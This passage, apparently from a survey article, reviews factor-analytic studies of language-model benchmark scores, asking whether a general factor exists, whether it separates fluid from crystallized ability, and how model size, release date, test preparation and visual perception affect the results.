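Much of the failure comes from how the tests were labeled. The three "fluid" tests were HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes; GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems; and some elementary math questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, a "reading" test in which the model picks the noun that fits a gap in a sentence, but at only 0.45 with the elementary math questions. The table gives averages calculated from the published correlations.

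| "Fluid" test | Average correlation with the other two fluid tests | Average correlation with the six knowledge and reading tests |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Elementary math questions | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Each fluid test correlated more strongly with the knowledge and reading tests than with the other fluid tests, so no fluid factor could have emerged from these correlations, whatever abilities the models had. HellaSwag was one of these fluid tests, but Burnell and colleagues had labeled it a test of domain knowledge.

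Guessing may also have lowered some of the correlations. Ilić and Gignac divided the questions from MMLU's elementary math exam between fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The models averaged 33 percent on the first set and 31 percent on the second, while guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Scores this close to chance are noisy, which would help explain why two sets from the same exam correlated at only 0.35.

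A group of knowledge and reading tests still shares variance beyond the general factor. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding Gc in language models, but it has no fluid counterpart. Psychologists who equate Gf with *g* could argue that the general factor is the fluid one. Ilić and Gignac declined to argue this because they considered their own fluid tests "at best, acceptable". None of the 12 tests resembled Raven's matrices.

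Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, later used a different method and found a similar structure in the same public leaderboard. They analyzed whether more than 4,000 language models answered individual questions correctly. They repeatedly sampled questions from six benchmarks, fitted six rival structures, and tested how well each predicted held-out answers. A bifactor model, with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, predicted best. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single general factor.

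The structure that fit the original data most closely also let the benchmark factors correlate with one another. It did worse on held-back answers, ranking them correctly only 77 percent of the time. A flexible model can therefore fit well by picking up chance patterns in the sample. Because the extra factors belong to benchmarks, they could reflect question format as easily as ability. Hardy and colleagues found that answers to some questions were still correlated after they had accounted for all the factors, whichever structure they used.

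### One factor in newer models, and tasks that stand apart

The models in those samples were mostly small and freely downloadable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a single factor in a sample that also includes leading commercial models, using scores on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.77 on this factor. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with a lot of factual content, and Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks on a computer, both had loadings of 0.83. The benchmarks did not form the two groups that a split between knowledge and reasoning should have produced.

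The researchers argue that this is partly because the benchmarks largely measure the same thing. So they built their own, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people, and gave it to ten models from 2025.

The first is based on Raven's matrices and has two versions. One uses geometric figures, and the other uses strings of characters, with hidden rules about such things as the number of vowels or the order of the letters. People did worse on the text puzzles, with nine volunteers getting about 44 percent right, compared with 81 percent for people in an earlier study of the image puzzles. The models did better on the text puzzles. GPT-5 solved 54 percent of them when it could choose among eight answers and 61 percent when it had to write its own, but only 28 percent of the image puzzles. The best model score on the image puzzles was 49 percent, from the open-weight model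 Qwen3-VL.

In the second test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for opening a box that it should know is empty. People usually have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models could see all their past moves. People who could also see their past moves scored 0.98 out of 1. On the hard image version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 and six of the ten models scored below 0.05. When the researchers added a text description of the same boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.99. In the third test, the model sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and more of the models reached the human range.

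A model's average score on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. The image version of Raven's matrices was the exception, at 0.09. This image test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Without Gemini 3 Pro, that correlation falls to about 0.65.

Many of these models may have struggled with the image puzzles because they read images badly. This is a simpler explanation than a fluid ability that ordinary benchmarks miss, because the text puzzles also require finding unfamiliar rules, and the best models matched or beat people on them. The researchers' examples partly support it. Some models invented visual features, but others read the figures correctly and looked for rules that were too elaborate. Overall, the tasks divided more clearly between text and images than between knowledge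 and reasoning. This pattern is closer to Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard's model of human abilities, which sorts them by the kind of material involved, than to Cattell's.

### Did reasoning models split the general factor?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the widely used "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If knowledge and reasoning are separable, a method that mainly improves reasoning should make scores on the two diverge. Krakauer looked for this divergence by dividing models into four periods and running a separate principal component analysis on each. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

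| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 to 64 percent, and a second component explained about 35 percent in the last period. Krakauer suggests that this second component separates "depth of search", at which reasoning models excel, from "breadth of recall". That distinction would be very close to the one between novel reasoning and stored knowledge.

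Four models are far too few to establish this. If scores follow a bell curve, two unrelated tests given to four models are as likely to correlate at around 0.9 as at around 0. Parallel analysis cannot be run on this period, and it kept only one component in each of the seven larger analyses Krakauer tried. The evidence is better for a modest decline before reasoning models arrived. When GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is added to the battery, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each.

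Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on the five tests. Seven of the ten correlations between tests were then negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the first component would produce an average close to this even without trade-offs. The component weighted the five tests almost equally, so the remaining scores add up to roughly zero for each model. A model that is above zero on one test must then be below zero on others, which for five tests forces an average correlation of about −1/4.

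Within those leftovers, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, at 0.59, and so did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. This split could be between deep reasoning and routine execution. It could also be between hard and easy tests, because the strongest models were running out of room to improve on the easier ones.

A much larger sample of recent models shows no clear split. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 entries from a July 2026 Artificial Analysis snapshot that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The snapshot lists the same model separately at different reasoning settings. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the variance. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser criterion both indicated one factor. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or require a series of actions with software did not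 form a separate factor.

Zhu then got a different answer by hiding one work benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, first with a single factor and then with three. With a linear formula, three factors predicted better than one, a modest improvement of about 4 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Two, four or five factors also beat one. The same held for the other eight benchmarks. With more flexible methods based on decision trees, however, the single factor predicted better.

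Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also chose the number of factors by testing how well they predicted scores. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23 percent of the table. They then hid some of these scores and tried to predict them. Predictions were most accurate with two factors. Two factors also explained more than 90 percent of the variance among models with complete scores on the same benchmarks. So the scores probably contain something beyond a general factor, even though the usual rules keep only one factor.

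### Broader and narrower sets of tests

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organization Epoch AI, describes what that extra dimension might be. It analyzed benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of vision and computer use. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks that contributed most to it. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis.

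Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, such as doing office work or using a desktop computer. They tended to do poorly at understanding video and at very hard math. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so the component might reflect one company's priorities. It does not match the distinction between Gf and Gc, because agentic work and research-level math both require planning and reasoning.

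Epoch AI also compared benchmarks two at a time. It sorted them into math, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair with at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a math benchmark predicts a model's rank on another math benchmark only slightly better than a coding benchmark does. These figures are based on few models per pair, and they are higher when the models span many years. One benchmark in the database covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

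Tests of agents show a weaker general factor. *Messier* (2026) groups agent benchmarks into programming, research and reasoning, office workflows, graphical interfaces, and calling software functions. Across 55 models, the first component explained 54.8 percent of the variance, and reaching 80 percent took three components. In contrast, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explained 95 percent of the variance across ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Ten models tested in a single field provide little evidence about general ability, but the difference shows how much the choice of tests can affect the result.

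### Why the number of factors differs

*From Benchmarks to Skills* found the most factors. According to Zhu, it found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The table lists it with the other studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor (66%) plus knowledge and reading |
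| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | General factor plus one per benchmark |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One component (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | One component (about 50%), a second borderline |
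| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 benchmarks | One factor by the usual rules, more by linear prediction |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 benchmarks | Two factors, over 90% together |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | First component 55%, three needed for 80% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | One component (95%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first component's share depends on how many tests there are. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the share is:

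first component's share = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × correlation

Here K is the number of tests. With a correlation of 0.5, four tests give a share of 62.5 percent and 40 tests give about 51 percent. Krakauer found a larger share than Epoch AI partly because Krakauer's analysis used five tests rather than several dozen.

The choice of tests also limits which factors an analysis can find. A factor needs several tests that share it, so a collection with only one visual test or one memory test cannot produce a visual or memory factor. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 entries to 66 at most. Epoch AI included several tests with images, and vision appeared in its second component. A fair search for Gf and Gc would need many good fluid tests and many knowledge tests, and none of these studies has both.

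The range of models sampled also affects the results. When Krakauer pooled the models from all four periods, the first component explained 93 percent of the variance on the four-test battery, more than in any single period. The pooled sample includes both GPT-3.5 and o1, whose scores are so far apart on every test that they obscure finer differences. *BenchScope* (2026) therefore treats the number of dimensions as dependent on both the benchmark and the models tested, and recommends recalculating it as new models appear. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that a sample of *n* models can reveal at most *n* − 1 dimensions, however many abilities exist.

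Many of the models are also related, because developers often make a new model by adjusting or merging existing ones. Variants of one model add much less information than the same number of unrelated models. Hardy and colleagues warn that these relationships make the results look more precise than they are and bias them toward the largest model families.

Researchers then have to deal with the gaps in their tables. Zhu kept only entries with every score, fewer than a quarter of the 421 that had enough scores to qualify. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which tends to repeat patterns already in the table. For a more detailed analysis of individual benchmarks, *Messier* gives a model the average rank wherever it has no result. This pulls correlations toward zero and can make abilities look more separate than they are.

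Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep can lead to different results. The Kaiser criterion, which *From Benchmarks to Skills* used together with a target for total variance, often keeps too many factors, but it can keep too few when one component dominates. In Zhu's data, the eigenvalues add up to 12 and the first is about 9.5, which leaves 2.5 for the other 11 components. A second component would need 40 percent of that remainder to reach the criterion's threshold of 1. A real but modest second ability could easily fall short and still improve predictions, as seems to have happened here.

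## Is the general factor an ability, or a trace of model size, date and shared training?

The general factor in benchmark scores may exist because some language models have more of a single ability than others. But models also differ in size, training compute, release date, training data, and how hard their developers worked on particular benchmarks. Any of these differences could make scores rise and fall together. The table shows what evidence would favor each explanation.

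| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| One underlying capacity | Scores still correlate among models that match in size, date and preparation, and training in one skill improves unrelated skills |
| Size and computing power | Correlations nearly vanish among models trained with equal computing power |
| Later release | Correlations nearly vanish among models released at about the same time |
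| Shared training data | Correlations weaken when models of equal size train on separate collections of text |
| Developers improving every benchmark at once | Correlations weaken on tests nobody prepared for, or after every model gets the same preparation |

Text that every model trained on cannot by itself make scores on different tests correlate, because it doesn't explain why one model outscores another. Shared text could produce that correlation only if some groups of models shared better text than others, and that text helped on every test.

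Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, model size could cause a general capacity.

### Model size

Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Kearns tested whether size could explain such a factor, using 4,395 freely downloadable models that ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, including logical deduction, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that change places. When researchers assembled BIG-Bench Hard, no language model had beaten the average person on any of its tasks.

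Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task's scores from model size, then subtracted the predictions. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62 to 49 percent of the total variance. Model size therefore accounts for only part of the general factor.

Size alone could not have produced a correlation as high as 0.64. It explained 52 percent of the variance in the task it predicted best and 12 percent in the task it predicted worst. If two tasks correlate only because both depend on size, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the shares of variance that size explains in each. The limit is 0.52 for two tasks that depend on size as much as the best-predicted one, and √(0.52 × 0.12), or 0.25, for the best-predicted task paired with the worst. But the number of weights is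 a crude measure. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, so the computing power used in training could explain some of what size does not.

Kearns goes further and argues that the single dominant factor was only a stand-in for model size. Kearns bases this on a comparison of several factor analyses. Some assume that scores rise with ability in a straight line, and others assume an S-shaped curve. Some also let model size influence the factors directly. The table shows the three analyses for which Kearns reports how the variance divides. The last column measures misfit, so lower is better.

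| Curve | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors | Misfit (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| S-shaped | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns prefers the last version and contrasts it with the first, but those two differ in both the curve and the treatment of size. In the middle row, the S-shaped curve alone broke up the dominant factor, and adding size then changed the result by one percentage point. The comparison is good evidence that the assumed curve matters, but it provides very little evidence about size.

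Kearns also points out that including size improves two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalize complexity. This shows that size helps predict benchmark scores, which would be true whether or not models have a general capacity. Including size also didn't remove its influence from the factors, since in the preferred version it still explains 38, 55 and 42 percent of the variance in the three largest ones.

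A split of 41 and 36 percent does not rule out a general factor either, because the analysis allows the factors to correlate, and a general factor could explain why they do. The three factors also look as much like levels of difficulty as kinds of ability. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and scores on it begin to rise in fairly small models. The second combines logical deduction with detecting sarcasm. The third covers tasks that require many steps, and it appears mostly in the largest models. None corresponds neatly to Gf or Gc.

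The effect of the curve varies between samples. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to scores from recent leading models, the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 91.8 percent.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* reports that only one of its eight factors clearly correlated with model size, and that correlation was due mainly to a single model. It attributes high scores on the other factors to a good match between the task and a model's training data and design. This is some evidence against the size explanation, but the test is weak because the study used varimax rotation, which tends to spread a general factor across several narrower ones.

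### Release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. In the July 2026 sample of 96 entries, date explained about half the variance in the first of three factors. When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the explained variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero or very large. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

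Zhu also had figures for training compute, the total amount of calculation in training, for 58 models. Among these, removing the effect of date lowered the share by 16.5 points, while removing the effects of both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Later models tend to be trained with more compute, so the two measures overlap.

Release date is a proxy for newer data, better methods and more training, so subtracting the date trend removes real progress too. Date is unlikely to fully explain the general factor, because scores also correlated strongly among the eight models that Krakauer grouped into a single 13-month period.

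### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the questions. They might add practice questions in the same format, or choose the mix of training data that produces the best scores. This practice is distinct from contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named it and measured its effects in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

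They studied 56 base models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of text fragments in its training data. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

score = chance score + α × (log of compute above a threshold) + θ × (1 for newer models, 0 for older ones)

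"Newer" means trained after November 2023, when developers' reports were beginning to mention practices of this kind. The θ term, the newer models' advantage at equal compute, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, which tests math. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and 600,000 math problems to prepare for GSM8K. After that, the newer models had no significant advantage on either.

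The researchers also reproduced the advantage by giving the extra training to only some of the older models, which then outperformed the rest by a similar margin. Giving it to all of the older models closed the gap.

Another experiment changed the format of HellaSwag and of ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the usual format, the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without seeing the options listed. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. They were far ahead when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the list. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests. A benchmark of stored knowledge can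 therefore depend heavily on a learned test-taking skill.

Preparing models for benchmarks could create a general factor, since a developer who prepares a model for every test will raise its scores on all of them. If so, giving every model equal practice should weaken the factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on the same practice material.

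The general factor became stronger. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent, and model rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among these models, uneven preparation had made the general factor look weaker and was not its source.

That common factor rose with training compute. It was strongest among Alibaba's Qwen models, where the first component explained 93 percent of the variance. These models span three generations, but they also range from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, so size is a likely reason for the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well base models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. The models' ranking on this test, before any practice, closely matched their rankings on the benchmarks after practice. The common factor may therefore reflect how well a model learned to predict text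 in general, which improves with compute.

None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion weights. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models further, so researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment on the leading commercial systems.

The results can also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small math model on different sets of 1,000 examples. Its score on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that needs only one solved example. After learning from that example, the model answers the test questions repeatedly and earns a reward when an answer matches its own most common answer. The model never sees the correct answers.

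Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that developers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions originally beat the base model by about 27 points on average, but the gap nearly disappeared after every model had the same practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

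But the practice may instead have taught the base model skills that the tuned versions had already learned. Equal training can close a real gap, so equal scores afterward show only that the gap was easy to close. The same objection applies to the earlier experiment on GSM8K, since 600,000 math problems can teach a model a good deal of math.

### A deep or a contingent factor

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities, and scores still rise together.

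AI systems have differed in how general their abilities are. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained mainly to predict web text, beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats the "Claudiness" component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on training for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, since it would make less sense if any good training improved everything. However, this specialized training might also help with other tasks.

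The experiments with equal practice suggest that both accounts are partly right. Models with more compute tended to do better across all 24 benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But among models with equal compute, much of the difference between older and newer ones came from preparation for particular kinds of test, which fits the contingent world. Even this preparation helped somewhat more widely, since practice on MMLU-style questions also removed the newer models' advantage on the reformatted versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

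Epoch AI suggests testing the two accounts with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. Scores on it should correlate with general capability in the deep world but need not in the contingent world, because nobody would have paid for that skill. However, outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

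The tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* come fairly close to this proposal, although they adapt well-known psychological tests. Models' overall scores on them correlated closely with their scores on standard benchmarks, which favors the deep world. But scores on the image puzzles hardly correlated with those benchmarks. This favors the contingent world, unless the models read the images badly.

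### Why language models make a poor sample

Most statistical tests assume that the test-takers are independent draws from a larger population. Language models are not, because developers design each new release to improve on earlier ones, as Krakauer points out. Many models are also variations on a few originals. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 network designs. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would leave the failures out of the sample. Kearns questions whether it makes sense to speak of a "population" of language models.

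A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much these relationships can matter. Suppose that *n* models fall into families of *m* models each, and that scores within a family correlate at ρ:

effective number of models = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 models in ten families of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 20, so the sample gives roughly as much information about the average score as 20 unrelated models would. Parallel analysis has the same problem if it compares the real scores with 1,000 independent rows of random numbers. The cutoff will be too low, and the analysis may keep factors that only separate one family from another.

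Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping models by family when they calculate margins of error, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. They can also keep only one entry per model. When Zhu did this, the sample shrank only from 96 to 89, but the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Removing release date changed the share slightly less, so small decisions about what counts as a separate model can affect the result as much as the explanation being tested.

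Language models, unlike most human test-takers, have companies working to raise their scores. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, analyzes this as a game in which developers can put effort into raising their benchmark scores. It proves that, with benchmarks run as they are now, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its effort. If the benchmark's designer gives every model the same practice before testing, there is one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof concerns idealized developers, but it helps explain why the relation between benchmark scores and ability may keep shifting.

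### What the general factor says about fluid ability

The general factor is useful for prediction. In Zhu's sample, models' averages on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variance in their scores on a work benchmark. So a model with a high average will probably do well on a similar new benchmark, whatever causes the correlation.

This doesn't mean that the model is good at unfamiliar problems. The close match between Gf and *g* in people rests on many tests of unfamiliar reasoning. Few language model benchmarks test this, and developers prepare their models for the well-known ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest general factor appeared after the models had practiced every task, when the tasks were least novel, so a factor like that can't be treated as a measure of fluid ability.

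The factor doesn't prove that there is a single underlying mechanism either. Under Thomson's sampling theory, a larger model might have more of the small elements that tests share.

Nor does it show that language models lack a separate fluid ability, since more compute could improve stored knowledge and novel reasoning together.

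## How do models' profiles compare with people's?

The general factor describes differences among language models, but how people rank against models depends heavily on the test. Science and engineering graduates solve about 98 percent of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly educated people working outside their field score 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Many language models show the opposite pattern, scoring high on GPQA and low on ARC-AGI.

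No single scale can describe both groups. In a one-dimensional item response model, expected scores on every benchmark rise with the same capability, so whichever has more of it, the graduates or a language model, should score higher on both tests.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, faced this problem when it added human scores to the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lab's one-dimensional version of the scale leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. In September 2026 the lab published a version that keeps them by scoring each test-taker on four abilities.

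### A scale with four abilities

Because each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, people can lead on one test and language models on another. A made-up example with only two abilities shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose a puzzle test has loadings of 1.5 on fluid ability and 0.2 on science, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. A four-option science exam has loadings of 0.2 on fluid ability and 1.5 on science, and a difficulty of 2. The item response equation then gives these expected scores:

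| Test-taker | Puzzle test | Science exam |
|---|---|---|
| Person (fluid 2, science 0) | 88% | 38% |
| Language model (fluid 0, science 3) | 40% | 94% |

The lab included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their scores come from published results, some of which are based on very few people. On VPCT, a test of visual physics, the human score comes from three volunteers. On a set of hard competition math problems, one computer science PhD student who does not especially like math represents skilled generalists, and one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represents experts.

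Because only 6 percent of the table was filled in, the lab had to make two assumptions to get the same set of abilities from every run. When it only ranked the human groups in advance, the runs still produced two different sets. All ten runs produced the four abilities below only after the lab also assumed that new releases usually improve on old ones.

| Ability, as the lab labels it | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
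|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath (very hard math), WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but no leading current model has taken the main tests |

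The evidence for more than one ability is much stronger than the evidence for these four in particular. The lab hid individual scores and compared how well different versions of the statistical model predicted them. On a logarithmic measure of accuracy, the final version beat the single-scale version by about 1,000 points, but it beat the same four-ability version without the ordering assumptions by only about 107.

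The positions of the human groups still differ between runs, which changes the main result for fluid intelligence. In six of the ten runs, the best models have probably passed average adults, but in the other four they are still behind.

Experts' lead on the fluid axis is also weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the lab's scores for experts comes from ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. Experts' position on that axis depends largely on the assumption that they are at least as good as everyone else, and so does any forecast of when models will overtake them.

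The science result is firmer because experts took those tests. On WMDP's chemistry questions, people with a chemistry PhD scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The lab notes that every model on this axis since 2023 is above the human groups, and interprets this as a sign that scores depend on breadth of recall. A language model has read about all of chemistry, including the parts outside any one chemist's specialty. However, this axis does not measure crystallized intelligence (Gc) alone, since FrontierMath also requires long chains of reasoning.

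### Does the fluid axis measure reasoning or sight?

All three tests that define the fluid axis use visual puzzles. In VPCT, for example, the test-taker sees a drawing of a ball above some ramps and predicts which bucket the ball will land in. People see the ramps easily, so a wrong answer usually means they misjudged the path. A language model could get the physics right and still fail because it misread the slope of a ramp.

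*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models make such mistakes. Its benchmark contains 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers kept a group only if at least three of them answered correctly. People answered 91 percent of the final originals correctly. The five best of the 18 language models tested scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try.

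About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. This share is partly due to the choice of questions, 58 percent of which include an image. Another language model classified the causes, though a second one gave the same cause in 84 percent of cases.

People and models tended to do well on different types of question. On the candidate questions, before the researchers removed those that people found hard, people did best on vision (84 percent) and worst on math and symbol manipulation (76 percent). On the final originals, models did best on math and symbols (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 narrower types of question, people's and models' accuracy correlated at −0.64. The researchers had chosen questions that made at least one model fail, so the sample exaggerates models' weaknesses,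 but this doesn't explain why those weaknesses are mostly visual.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. If the models saw the pictures correctly but reasoned badly, more reasoning should help. They measured how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts at each. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a higher reasoning setting raised this figure from 55 to 98 percent on math and symbols, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

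Other visual tests suggest a similar weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent failures on a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks requiring intuitive visual judgment. It attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring what a picture implies but does not show, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning.

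None of these studies tested the fluid axis directly. Poor vision is a better explanation for failures on VPCT than for failures on the ARC puzzles, because testers usually give models the ARC grids as rows of numbers. A model still has to work out the shapes from those rows, while a person sees them at a glance in a colored grid. So the axis probably reflects both rule-finding and perception, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

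An axis made of visual puzzles is also a narrow measure of fluid intelligence (Gf). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that CHC theory divides Gf into deduction, which psychologists test mostly with words; reasoning about quantities; and induction, which they often test with figures. A model that is excellent at deduction but poor at reading diagrams would score low on this axis.

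Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models an IQ test first published in 1996. The largest models had estimated IQs of 111 to 131. But the top models averaged about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones, roughly the 95th and 58th percentiles for people. Every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern.

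The models, which included GPT-4, were old by the time the study appeared. They also did badly with numbers. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of numerical ones, and no model solved more than 20 percent of the missing-number puzzles. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models now handle easy math almost perfectly. The visual gap has narrowed but has lasted longer than the numerical one. The test's age is also a problem, because it was published in 1996 and its material has had plenty of time to enter training data.

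### A profile taken from human theory

The lab derived its four abilities from the data, though its assumptions partly shaped them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead chose the abilities in advance, taking them from CHC theory. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory, is a co-author.

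The definition has ten domains worth 10 percent each, and a score of 100 percent would count as AGI. Each domain contains narrower abilities with their own points. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 percent each. The definition describes tasks for each ability but does not set specific questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available.

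| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
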